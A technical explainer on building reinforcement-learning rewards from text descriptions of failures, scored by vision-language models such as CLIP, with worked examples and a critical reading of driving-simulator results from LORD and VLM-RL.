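# Rewards built from descriptions of failures in robot and agent control

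## How a description of a failure becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Designers usually compute that number from measurements, such as a car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane, but some researchers compute it from a sentence. The sentence can be a failure description, which states an undesired event or state, such as "a collision is happening". A separate model compares the program's current situation with the sentence and returns a failure score, which should be high when the two match. Training then steers the program towards situations with a low score. Most experiments of this kind use simulated cars, and a smaller number use navigation tasks, robot arms or text-based agents.

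### Rewards, returns and the problem of the rare crash

The program being trained is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines a state as a complete description of the environment at one moment and an observation as a partial one. For a simulated car, the state would include the position and speed of every vehicle on the map, while the observation might be one camera image. A policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions, such as braking or changing lane. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

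An episode is one run from a starting state to an end that the designer defines. In *VLM-RL*, a driving study in the CARLA simulator, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) ended an episode when the car hit anything, strayed more than three metres from the centre line of the road, or stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds.

At each step the agent receives a reward, the number that rates the result. The agent's objective is the sum of rewards over the episode, the return, and most algorithms discount rewards that lie further off:

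$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 30 steps away counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one.

Suppose that a crash brings a reward of −10 and every other step brings zero. Until the first crash, all actions earn the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. If the first crash comes at step 30, the return from the start of the episode is about −7.4. That number covers thirty actions, though perhaps only one of them, a late lane change, caused the crash. To separate the lane change from the harmless actions around it, the algorithm has to compare many episodes, some with the crash and some without. Many algorithms also keep a running estimate of the return to expect from each state, and over repeated updates the crash lowers the estimates for the states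 that led up to it. The agent can learn from this reward, but it needs many crashes to do so.

Huang and colleagues point out that the standard sparse reward for success in driving, 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, also gives little to learn from in most of the states a car passes through. The usual remedy is a hand-written formula with terms such as speed and distance to the next waypoint. Writing one takes expertise and a lot of tuning, and the terms can conflict.

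Harm can also be tracked separately from reward, as a cost. An agent maximises reward, so if harm only reduces the reward, a large enough gain can outweigh it. Constrained learning instead looks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit.

Keeping a separate tally of failures does not make the signal less rare. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, note that in common driving benchmarks the cost becomes nonzero only at the moment of collision, so a car heading for a barrier gets no direct signal of the hazard. A picture of the same scene might already show the barrier filling the view. If a model could score each picture against a description of the failure, the agent would get a signal at every step without anyone having to write a formula for it. For this to work, Tetteh and Fleming add, the score has to change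 before the impact, and the learning rule has to preserve that timing.

### Pictures and sentences in one space

The comparison needs a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images or video to text. Much of the work uses CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Because the lengths match, one can treat the two embeddings as arrows in the same space and measure the angle between them.

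Training is what makes the angle meaningful. Radford and colleagues took 32,768 image-text pairs at a time and computed the similarity of every image to every text in the batch, more than a billion combinations. They then adjusted both encoders so that similarity rose for the true pairs and fell for all the mismatched ones. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two arrows divided by the product of their lengths:

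$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Let the text "two cars have collided" have the embedding (4, 3), a picture of a crash (3, 4) and a picture of an empty road (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The crash picture's similarity to the text is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96. The empty road's is (4 × −3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0. A designer who wants the agent to avoid crashes can use a reward that rises as this similarity falls, usually one minus the similarity. The reward is then 0.04 for the crash and 1 for the empty road.

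CLIP's training pushes the right caption above the other captions in the batch but doesn't tie cosine values to probabilities, so a cosine of 0.96 here does not mean a 96% chance that the picture shows a collision. An agent rewarded with this cosine learns to change the angle between the image and text vectors. Whether that amounts to avoiding crashes depends on how closely the angle corresponds to actual crashes.

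When a goal has a definite look, the angle between the image and text embeddings can track success well enough to serve as a reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP similarity as its only reward and texts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each task they ran four random seeds, kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, and had a human rater judge 100 of its runs. Five of eight tasks reached 100% success, including kneeling and the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms both failed every time. Keeping only the best checkpoint somewhat inflates these figures, and only the largest public CLIP model worked for the humanoid tasks. In a separate test, where a car has to climb a hill, training failed until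 the researchers replaced the simulator's abstract graphics with realistic textures.

### Why describe the failure

Kneeling is one posture, and "put carrot in bowl", an example from Huang and colleagues, is one arrangement of objects, but "drive safely" does not describe any single scene. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) observe in *LORD*, the study that introduced the opposite reward for driving, that there are "infinite ways to keep safe", so the embedding of a sentence about safe driving gives nothing concrete to compare a traffic scene with. A collision is easy to picture, so they replaced the goal "ego is driving safely", where "ego" is the controlled car, with the failure description "a collision is happening".

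Any advantage of describing unsafe states rather than safe ones comes from how the encoder works, since a text that picked out every unsafe state would also pick out every safe one by exclusion. The encoder needs a text whose matching pictures resemble one another. Crashes share visible features such as contact between vehicles, while safe driving includes an empty motorway, a queue at a red light and a slow overtaking manoeuvre in the rain. The case for describing failures therefore weakens quickly when the failure has no distinctive look. For example, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a single still image may not capture speed or acceleration, so it may not show that a car is being driven too fast.

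Another reason to state rules in ordinary language is that people without technical training can write them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, set the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" beside its equivalent in mathematical notation, a sum over time steps with a nested condition on earlier ones. The owner of a household robot could write the sentence but probably not the formula. A prohibition also still applies when the task changes. The lava stays forbidden whether the agent is collecting balls or keys, so an agent that has learned to interpret the rule can apply it to a new task.

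However, a list of failures is never complete. The experiments in *LORD* covered only collisions. Ye and colleagues name running a red light and occupying an emergency lane among the failures still to add, and propose adding a description for each. That helps only with failures somebody has thought of. An opposite reward still gives the agent its full value for an accident that nobody described, if it looks unlike the accidents on the list.

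The other weakness is that a reward for avoiding a failure doesn't specify what to do instead. A car can avoid most collisions by staying parked. Yang and colleagues warn that large negative rewards for violations can destabilise training and produce agents that refuse to move, and Huang and colleagues object that failure descriptions alone "lack positive guidance". The driving results partly support this objection. In all three traffic settings that Ye and colleagues tested, with 17 evaluation runs each, their agents covered less distance than a rival whose reward included speed. However, they drove further than an agent with a constant reward for surviving, so rewarding the opposite of a failure does not necessarily produce an agent that refuses to move.

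The same gap can mislead anyone who measures safety by counting harm. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated policies on a walled race track, mostly with three training seeds per method and 50 test episodes per policy. No policy completed even one stage of the route, and the lower costs largely reflected less distance travelled. Low harm is hard to interpret without a measure of progress. In practice, most designers pair the failure description with something positive, such as an ordinary task reward or a success description (a text that states a desired state, like "the road is clear with no car accidents").

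### Three routes from text to number

CLIP similarity is one way to turn a description into a number, and it is the easiest to set up because it needs no training data about the task. It is poorly suited to rules like the one about lava and water, where whether a state counts as a violation depends on the agent's earlier actions, which a single image doesn't show.

A model trained to recognise violations can handle such rules. Yang and colleagues trained one alongside the agent in a grid world. It takes the text of the prohibition and the agent's view of the nearby squares, marks the squares the text forbids, and predicts how many visits the rule allows. For rules about the order of events, it also stores the squares the agent has already visited. Training it required penalties from the simulator whenever the agent broke a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language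 Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes that requirement by having pre-trained language models predict the penalty from the prohibition and a text version of the observation. The paper attributes some over-caution in its agents to this predictor, which may classify risky but safe actions as violations.

The remaining approach uses a generative model, one that writes text, to describe or judge the scene. The model can write a description that fits the current danger, whereas a fixed sentence about colliding cars is of little use when the danger is a pedestrian. In *DriveMind* (2025), a driving system, a detector flags scenes unlike the recent ones. For each flagged scene, a generative model writes a "present" description of the scene as it is and an "ideal" description of the scene as it should be, and both enter the reward. The drawback is that the quality of the reward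 now depends on what the model writes.

Whichever method is used, the scoring model normally runs only during training. Rocamonde and colleagues store the agent's observations as it practises, pass them through CLIP in batches at regular intervals, and compute the text embedding once. Ye and colleagues use their scoring model in the same way, and at test time their policy chooses actions using only the positions, speeds and orientations of nearby vehicles. The policy in Tetteh and Fleming's study never receives the images that CLIP scores, even in training. Huang and colleagues leave the large model out of the finished car because waiting for its output would delay decisions that have to be immediate. The agent of Yang and colleagues is an exception because its policy takes the map of forbidden squares as an input, so the model that draws the map has to keep running after training.

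A policy that acts without the scoring model is fast, but the model no longer checks its actions. The policy keeps whatever behavior the scores produced in training, so if the model gave a dangerous state a low failure score, the policy may have learned to enter that state.

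## Scoring how far a state is from a described failure

The opposite reward comes from LORD, which Ye and colleagues, a team at Bosch, released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. At each step $t$, one encoder turns the observation $o_t$ into an embedding, another does the same for the failure description $d$, and the agent receives

$$r_t = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E_{\text{obs}}(o_t),\, E_{\text{text}}(d)\big)$$

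Ye and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, and most of them drove safely on a simulated motorway. Another team later tried the same reward in a more realistic simulator, and their car hardly moved. Knowing how much of the reward comes from the comparison with the text, and how much from the 1 in front of it, helps explain both results.

### Three versions of the observation

Ye and colleagues built three versions of the reward, which differ in what the encoder receives. They did not fine-tune any of the encoders.

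The first version uses a single image and CLIP. The simulator, Highway-env, shows the road from above and draws vehicles as plain rectangles: green for the controlled car, blue for the others, and red after a crash. CLIP's training data probably contained few pictures like this, so the researchers replaced the rectangles with realistic images of cars, removed the background and cropped the picture to a square centred on the controlled car. That car was now white, so they changed the failure description to "White car collides with a blue car." Rocamonde and colleagues had made a similar change for their hill-climbing car.

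To capture speed as well, the second version stacks the latest 30 frames of video (two seconds) and passes them to S3D, a model that relates video to text. S3D was trained on short clips of people demonstrating everyday tasks, which look very different from a motorway seen from above. The second version uses the same failure description as the image version.

The third version replaces the picture with text. A program reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from the simulator and uses the distance and difference in speed to compute the time to collision with each one. If the controlled car will reach a vehicle in its own lane within five seconds, the program writes a sentence such as "A collision will be happening in 3s." Otherwise it writes "No foreseeable collision in 5s." It adds a conditional sentence when a lane change would cause a crash. SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences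 into embeddings, then compares this text with "a collision is happening".

In the text version, the simulator measures the danger before any language model is involved. A designer could turn the time to collision directly into a penalty with one line of code. If an agent trained with this version drives well, that is evidence that time to collision makes a useful reward, but only weak evidence that a pretrained model can recognise a dangerous scene.

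Ye and colleagues also plotted the reward in many states against the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, to check whether the reward fell as danger rose. All three versions gave lower rewards to collisions, and the reward tended to fall as the time to collision shrank, especially when the controlled car was close to the one ahead and gaining on it. Some collisions also occurred when the car in front was far away or pulling ahead, presumably with vehicles in other lanes or behind. The researchers concede that the two measurements are not enough to judge the reward in such states.

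### Results on a simulated motorway

The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps from recent experience. It received measurements of up to 33 vehicles and chose among five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Built-in controllers then do the steering and accelerating, according to documentation by the Farama Foundation, which hosts the simulator. By default, the agent decides once per second, according to the foundation's *Highway* page.

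Training took place on four lanes with fairly light traffic, in episodes of up to 60 seconds. Each test lasted 30 seconds and used either the training setting or one of two denser settings with five lanes. A test counted as a success if the car completed all 30 steps without a collision.

Ye and colleagues compared their method with two main alternatives. GRAD, an earlier reinforcement learning method, gives a reward of 0.2 per step for surviving, plus a speed bonus that rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.8 at 40 m/s. The constant-reward baseline gives only the 0.2. They also trained agents on descriptions of success, using the similarity itself as the reward. The description was "White car drives safely." for images and video and "Ego is driving safely." for text.

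Each success rate is calculated from 17 episodes, so one episode changes the rate by 5.88 percentage points. The table gives successes out of 17, with the percentage in brackets.

| Reward in training | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 17 (100%) | 15 (88.24%) | 9 (52.94%) |
| GRAD | 16 (94.12%) | 15 (88.24%) | 10 (58.82%) |
| Failure description, image | 17 (100%) | 15 (88.24%) | 11 (64.71%) |
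| Failure description, video | 17 (100%) | 15 (88.24%) | 14 (82.35%) |
| Failure description, text | 17 (100%) | 16 (94.12%) | 10 (58.82%) |
| Success description, image | 12 (70.59%) | 8 (47.06%) | 5 (29.41%) |
| Success description, video | 17 (100%) | 13 (76.47%) | 10 (58.82%) |
| Success description, text | 17 (100%) | 13 (76.47%) | 4 (23.53%) |

Several of the differences that Ye and colleagues highlight are only one or two episodes. In the training traffic, all three failure-description agents succeed in one more episode than GRAD. In the denser setting, the text version also leads by one episode. In the densest traffic, the image version beats GRAD by one episode and the constant reward by two, while the text version ties with GRAD and beats the constant reward by one. Only the video version has a larger lead there, beating GRAD by four episodes and the constant reward by five.

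The study also compares its agents with DiLu, in which a large language model chooses every action, and reports DiLu's success rates as 70%, 65% and 35%. None of these is an exact multiple of 1/17, so they probably come from a different number of episodes.

The differences between failure and success descriptions are clearer. The failure description did better in seven of the nine pairs and tied in the other two, both in the training traffic. In the densest traffic it led by six episodes for images and text and by four for video. Its smallest lead was two episodes, for video in the denser setting.

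Even a gap of six episodes out of 17 is not conclusive. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time for images and for text, and a gap at least as large as the video agents' four episodes 26% of the time. Seven differences in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them. But the test only accounts for luck in the traffic each agent met. The tables give one figure per reward, with no spread across training runs, and a second agent trained on the same reward might have scored quite differently.

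### The bonus for staying alive

There is a more basic problem with reading these results as a success for the failure description. Write $s_t$ for the similarity at step $t$, and suppose that the episode lasts $T$ steps. The return is then

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (1 - s_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t s_t$$

The first sum depends only on how long the episode lasts, not on the text. The source code published by the Farama Foundation shows that a crash ends the episode in Highway-env, so an agent that crashes loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

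Suppose, for illustration, that the encoder gives safe scenes a similarity of 0.26 and collisions 0.30. The rewards, one minus the similarity, are 0.74 and 0.70, which is equivalent to a constant bonus of 0.74 per step and a penalty of 0.04 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that survives all 30 steps collects 30 × 0.74 = 22.2, while a car that crashes on the tenth step collects 9 × 0.74 + 0.70 = 7.36. The car that crashes collects 14.84 less, of which 14.80 is the bonus for the 20 steps it never reached and 0.04 comes from the comparison with the text.

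The agent would learn to avoid crashes even if the encoder scored safe scenes as closer to the described failure than collisions. If safe scenes scored 0.30 and collisions 0.26, surviving all 30 steps would give a total reward of 30 × 0.70 = 21, while crashing on the tenth step would give 9 × 0.70 + 0.74 = 7.04.

Researchers in imitation learning ran into this effect some years earlier. In their setup, a classifier scores how closely the agent's behavior resembles an expert's, and the agent earns a reward based on that score. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common form of this reward is always positive, while the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends. The agent therefore gains by keeping the episode going, however the classifier scores its behavior. The paper concludes that when any positive reward would often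 solve the task, good performance is hard to credit to the model that produced the reward, which applies equally well to LORD.

If the reward were $-s_t$, without the 1, the scenes would be ranked the same way, with collisions still worst. But in the first example, 30 safe steps would now give a total reward of $-7.8$, while crashing on the first step would give $-0.30$, so the best policy would be to crash at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, Highway-env forbids negative rewards because an agent that expects nothing better may cause a collision just to end the episode.

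The size of the penalty relative to the bonus depends on the encoder. SentenceBERT may well separate "A collision will be happening in 3s." from "No foreseeable collision in 5s." by much more than 0.04, which would make the text matter more. The constant-reward baseline is the best available check, because it keeps a survival bonus and drops the text. It succeeded in 17, 15 and 9 episodes. In the training traffic it did as well as all three opposite rewards, and in the denser setting it matched two of them and fell one episode short of the third. Most of the collision avoidance in those two settings can therefore be explained without the failure descriptions.

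The same baseline also changes how to read the comparison with success descriptions. In the densest traffic, the constant reward brought 9 successes. The image agent succeeded 11 times with the failure description and 5 times with the success description, and the text agent 10 and 4 times. In both cases, the success description fell further below the constant reward than the failure description rose above it, so the main finding is that the success description did harm. Ye and colleagues suggest that the success description did worse with images and video because agents in the denser setting learned to accelerate and neglected collisions. Video is again the exception, with 14 successes for the failure description and 10 for the success description, both above the constant reward.

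The comparison also changes the size of the reward, not only the wording. The reward is one minus the similarity with a failure description, and the similarity with a success description. If both similarities are around 0.28, the first agent receives about 0.72 per step and the second about 0.28. A fluctuation of 0.04 in similarity is then less than 6% of the first agent's reward but 14% of the second's. The second agent therefore has less to lose from a crash, relative to what it can gain from small rises in similarity. Its poor record may come partly from the smaller reward, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the wording.

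One simple way to separate them is to add a constant to the success reward until both agents earn about the same on average. Another is to give the state after an episode ends its own reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues do. In the example above, the crashed car would then keep receiving 0.70 for each remaining step and finish with 21.36, against 22.2 for the safe car. The whole difference of 0.84 would come from the failure description, so an agent that still avoided collisions would have learned to do so from the text.

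The failure descriptions did make the cars drive faster than the bonus alone did. In the training traffic, where none of these agents crashed, the constant-reward car covered 610 metres in 30 seconds (20.3 m/s). The image version covered 694 metres (23.1 m/s), the text version 682 and the video version 630. Perhaps the agents learned to overtake to reach emptier road, where no car is close enough to suggest a collision. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the car passes the vehicles in the lane to its left and then moves over to gain space.

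### When the car is able to stop

The constant-reward car's 20.3 m/s was close to the lowest speed it could choose. According to the Farama Foundation, a controlled vehicle in Highway-env follows one of a fixed list of target speeds, which are 20, 25 and 30 m/s by default. Ye and colleagues extended the list to 40 m/s but left the minimum at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Because their agents could not stand still, the distances they covered can't show whether an opposite reward is enough to make a car drive. The constant-reward agent was rewarded only for surviving, and it might have stopped if the simulator had allowed it.

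Huang and colleagues tested the opposite reward in one such simulator, CARLA, to compare it with their own method, which pairs a failure description with a success description. The agent had continuous control of the steering and of a combined throttle and brake. It drove in Town 2, a small European-style town with T-junctions and single-lane roads, among 20 other cars on autopilot. It saw an overhead map of its surroundings, its own speed and controls, and the next 15 points on its route. Each time it reached a destination it received a new one, until it had driven three kilometres in total or the episode ended for another reason.

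Training lasted one million steps, with three random seeds for each method. The training figures below are averages at the end of training. For the tests, the researchers took the best checkpoint from each run and had it drive ten fixed routes. They also trained agents on a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, using both PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard algorithm.

| Reward | Average speed in training (km/h) | Distance per training episode (m) | Training episodes with a collision | Test routes completed |
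|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per collision, SAC | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.3% | 0% |
| −1 per collision, PPO | 0.26 | 2.95 | 12% | 0% |
| LORD | 0.08 | 4.94 | 9.5% | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.1 | 817 | 92% | 67% |

With LORD alone, the car covered about five metres per episode. In the tests it averaged 45 metres, only 2% of the route. The plain collision penalty did no better.

Under the collision penalty, no policy can earn more than zero, and a parked car that nobody hits earns zero, the same as a perfect driver. Standing still is therefore one of the best possible solutions, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a local optimum, a solution that the agent can't improve by small changes. It is also much easier to learn than driving, because an untrained agent that tries to drive will crash and collect penalties.

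The opposite reward also does not reward progress. A car parked on a quiet street looks nothing like a collision, so it receives close to the full reward at every step. Driving down the same street yields about as much per step but risks ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the equivalent problem in imitation learning, where an agent that receives a non-negative reward at every step may keep circling to collect more reward and never finish its task.

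The rule that ended an episode after 90 seconds below 1 km/h gave the agent little reason not to park, because discounting makes the eventual loss of reward almost negligible. If an agent acts ten times per second with γ = 0.99, a reward 90 seconds away counts for about 0.01% of an immediate one. A collision in the next few seconds would reduce its return far more than ending the episode 90 seconds later.

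Rewards based on descriptions of success can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues also tested three rewards that used success descriptions alone, and those cars averaged between 0.15 and 0.47 km/h in training and completed no test route either. One of these rewards measured how far the scene had moved from "a car" towards "a car is driving safely". The standstill is therefore not a reason to describe success instead of failure. None of these rewards, whether based on failure or success, includes a measurement of progress.

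The test is limited evidence against LORD because Huang and colleagues adapted the method themselves, and their simulator, controls and policy inputs differed from those in the original study. They acknowledge that LORD's earlier success came in a simpler environment with discrete actions. *DriveMind* reports a similar outcome, also in Town 2 with three seeds. Penalty-only rewards produced no meaningful motion, and LORD and three other rewards based on vision-language models either stagnated or steered badly. But *DriveMind* uses largely the same set of rival methods, so it adds less evidence than a fully independent test would. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still counts LORD among the state-of-the-art rewards of this kind for driving.

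A reward for speed or progress is easy to add, since the car's speed is already available. Ye and colleagues made the same point when their own agents covered less ground than GRAD. They added a speed reward to the text version and tested it again. In the densest traffic, it succeeded in 11 of 17 episodes and covered 716 metres, while GRAD succeeded in 10 and covered 665 metres. In the training traffic, the text version with the speed reward succeeded in 16 episodes, one fewer than without it.

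In CARLA, too, the speed reward kept the car from staying parked. The average speed in training rose from 0.08 to 18.1 km/h, and the car completed two thirds of the test routes. However, it collided in 92% of training episodes, partly because a car that keeps moving has up to three kilometres per episode in which to hit something. The ranking reverses when collisions are counted per kilometre. LORD with the speed reward had 5.4, while the SAC agent with the collision penalty, which travelled only 21 centimetres per episode, had 14,009. But in the tests, LORD with the speed reward had an average collision speed of 2.80 km/h, the highest of all the methods compared, which also points to unsafe driving.

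The earlier example suggests why a speed reward can outweigh the failure description. If full speed adds 0.8 per step, as in GRAD, and a scene that looks like a collision lowers the reward by 0.04, the agent gains 20 times as much from driving fast as it loses by approaching danger. Only the prospect of the episode ending still discourages it from approaching danger. A designer can increase the penalty or reduce the speed reward until the two balance, but finding the right weights takes trial and error, which computing the reward from a sentence was partly meant to avoid.

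## Pairing a failure description with a success description

An opposite reward rates each scene by a single similarity, which is hard to interpret alone. A similarity of 0.25 to "two cars have collided with each other on the road" might mean a near miss or ordinary traffic, since any picture of cars on a road partly matches that sentence. Comparing the picture with a second text gives the number a reference point. Huang and colleagues added the success description "the road is clear with no car accidents" and based a driving reward, VLM-RL, on the difference between the two similarities. Their method completed more test routes than any other in their study, but the reward also includes measurements of the car's speed and position, which may account for much of the result.

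### Three ways to use a second text

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared each picture with several texts at once. They trained agents in a simulated house, where the tasks included finding and lifting objects, and on an emulated Android device, where the task was to open a given app. Besides the text for the current goal, they used distractor texts, which describe other goals in the same environment. A softmax converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

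$$p = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, g)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\text{sim}(v, t_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the picture, $g$ is the embedding of the goal text, and the $t_k$ are the embeddings of the goal and distractor texts. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect $p$. The agent receives a reward of 1 when $p$ exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise.

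If the goal text has a similarity of 0.25 and two distractors have 0.22 each, then at $\tau = 0.01$ the goal's share is about 0.91. A darker picture might lower all three similarities by 0.10, but the share would stay at 0.91 because it depends only on the differences between them. For the same reason, a picture unrelated to all three texts can also score 0.91 if its similarity to the goal text happens to be 0.03 higher than its similarity to each distractor.

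In both environments, agents that maximised this reward also earned more of the true task reward. A steady gap remained between the two rewards because the scoring model made mistakes. Baumli and colleagues did not see the true reward fall while the model's reward kept rising, though they note that this holds only within their training budget.

Rocamonde and colleagues use a neutral baseline as the second text. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". They scale all embeddings to length 1, draw the line $L$ through the baseline $b$ and the goal $g$, and move the picture's embedding part of the way towards its projection on that line:

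$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\lambda\, \text{proj}_L v + (1-\lambda)\, v - g\big\|^2$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the reward is just the similarity between the picture and the goal. At $\lambda = 1$, it depends only on the picture's position along the line. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

The humanoid learned to kneel and do the splits with $\lambda = 0$, so those successes are not evidence for the projection. Smaller tests do support it. The hill-climbing car with realistic textures succeeded every time at most settings of $\lambda$. For kneeling, the projection brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with the smaller CLIP models.

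The contrasting reward of Huang and colleagues uses a success description $g$ and a failure description $f$:

$$R = \alpha\,\text{sim}(v, g) - \beta\,\text{sim}(v, f)$$

The weights add up to 1, and the researchers set both to 0.5.

The three formulas are more alike than they look. With a single distractor $t$, the softmax becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\text{sim}(v, g) - \text{sim}(v, t))/\tau\big)}$$

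which depends only on the difference between two similarities. The same is true of the projection at $\lambda = 1$. If the baseline is at position 0 on the line and the goal at position 1, the picture's position is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{sim}(v, g) - \text{sim}(v, b)}{\|g - b\|^2}$$

and the reward rises with it until the picture passes the goal. Given the same two texts, all three formulas would therefore rank most pictures in the same order.

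The choice of the second text probably matters more than the formula. In Huang and colleagues' driving version of the projection, the baseline "a car" and the goal "a car is driving safely" differ only by a phrase that has no definite visual appearance. A failure description gives a more visible contrast.

### What the subtraction removes

With equal weights and embeddings of length 1, the contrasting reward is

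$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v \cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2}\, v \cdot f = v \cdot \frac{g - f}{2}$$

Subtracting the picture's similarity to the failure text from its similarity to the success text cancels the part that the two texts share. Let $v$, $g$ and $f$ be the vectors for the picture, the success text and the failure text. Write $m = (g + f)/2$ for the shared part and $d = (g - f)/2$ for the part in which the texts differ, so that $g = m + d$ and $f = m - d$. The picture's similarity to the success text is then $v \cdot m + v \cdot d$, and its similarity to the failure text is $v \cdot m - v \cdot d$. Half the difference is $v \cdot d$, which is the projection of the picture onto the direction from the failure text to the success text, multiplied by half the distance between them.

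For example, if a picture has a similarity of 0.22 to the success text and 0.25 to the failure text, the shared part contributes 0.235 to both, and the contrasting reward is −0.015 with both weights at 0.5. If more realistic graphics raise both similarities by 0.05, the contrasting reward stays at −0.015, but an opposite reward falls from 0.75 to 0.70 even though the scene is no more dangerous. The shared part cancels completely only when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a fifth of it remains.

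The subtraction can also remove information the designer needs. Huang and colleagues plotted the similarities for a car that drives off the road. Its similarity to the success text fell, as it should, but so did its similarity to the failure text, and the difference hardly changed. They attribute this to their texts, which describe collisions and don't mention leaving the road. It may also be because both sentences contain the word "road", so leaving the road mostly changes the part they share, which the subtraction removes. Both sentences also mention accidents or collisions, and if the encoder gives little weight to the word "no", some of that meaning cancels as well.

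The opposite reward would have done worse in this example. The similarity to the failure text fell as the car left the road, so this reward would have risen.

Two other plots show the pair working as intended. When a car ran into the back of another, similarity to the success text fell and similarity to the failure text rose. In a side collision, similarity to the success text barely changed, but similarity to the failure text peaked, so the success similarity minus the failure similarity still dropped. These are single examples, so they can't show how often the scores behave this way.

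### From a score to a target speed

Huang and colleagues do not give the contrasting reward to the agent directly. They first clip it to the range from −0.03 to 0, so that anything lower counts as −0.03 and anything higher as 0, and then rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = \frac{\text{clip}(R, -0.03, 0) + 0.03}{0.03}$$

The rescaled score sets a target speed, $c$ times the maximum speed. The reward for the step is then a product:

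$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|\text{speed} - c \cdot \text{speed}_{\max}|}{\text{speed}_{\max}}\right) \times \text{centre} \times \text{angle} \times \text{stability}$$

The last three terms also lie between 0 and 1. They measure how close the car is to the middle of its lane, how well it points along the road and how steadily it keeps its sideways position. The researchers then weight this product and add it to a sparse reward for completing the task.

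The picture with similarities of 0.22 and 0.25 had a contrasting reward of −0.015, which rescales to $c = 0.5$, or half the maximum speed. If the maximum is 30 km/h, a car doing 15 km/h gets a speed term of 1, while a car standing still or doing 30 km/h gets 0.5. Because the terms multiply, a car far out of its lane gets almost no reward at any speed. This makes up for the text-based reward not detecting that a car has left the road.

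The texts therefore have a different role here than in an opposite reward. The table gives the speed term for three scores and three speeds.

| Rescaled score | Standing still | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (resembles the failure) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (resembles the success at least as much) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A car parked on a clear road gets no reward, which removes the incentive that kept LORD's car at a standstill. But a car standing still in a scene that resembles a collision gets as much reward as one driving at full speed on an empty road. The reward only trains the agent to drive slowly in scenes that look dangerous, not to prefer safe scenes to dangerous ones.

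Huang and colleagues plotted the reward for a car approaching a stationary vehicle, and it was highest while the car stood still behind the vehicle. Stopping there is sensible, but an agent could in principle collect close to the full reward by finding a stopped vehicle and waiting behind it until the 90-second limit for slow cars ended the episode. The trained car averaged 19.3 km/h in the tests, so it did not do this.

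The survival bonus is also back, since the product is never negative and a collision ends the episode.

### When both texts fit equally well

If a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to both texts, the contrasting reward is 0, the rescaled score is 1 and the target is full speed. A picture that fits the success text much better gets the same target speed. The target speed starts to fall only when the picture is more similar to the failure text than to the success text, and it reaches zero when the difference is 0.06.

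A picture that fits a collision as well as a clear road calls for full speed. This does not necessarily reward ambiguity, because cosine similarities to different texts do not share a natural zero. The failure sentence mentions two cars, so it may be closer than the success sentence to every picture with traffic in it, dangerous or not. If its similarity is 0.03 higher in a typical picture, a picture with no information about danger scores −0.015 and calls for half speed, and a tie is a real sign that the road is clear. If there is no such difference between the texts, the uninformative picture calls for full speed.

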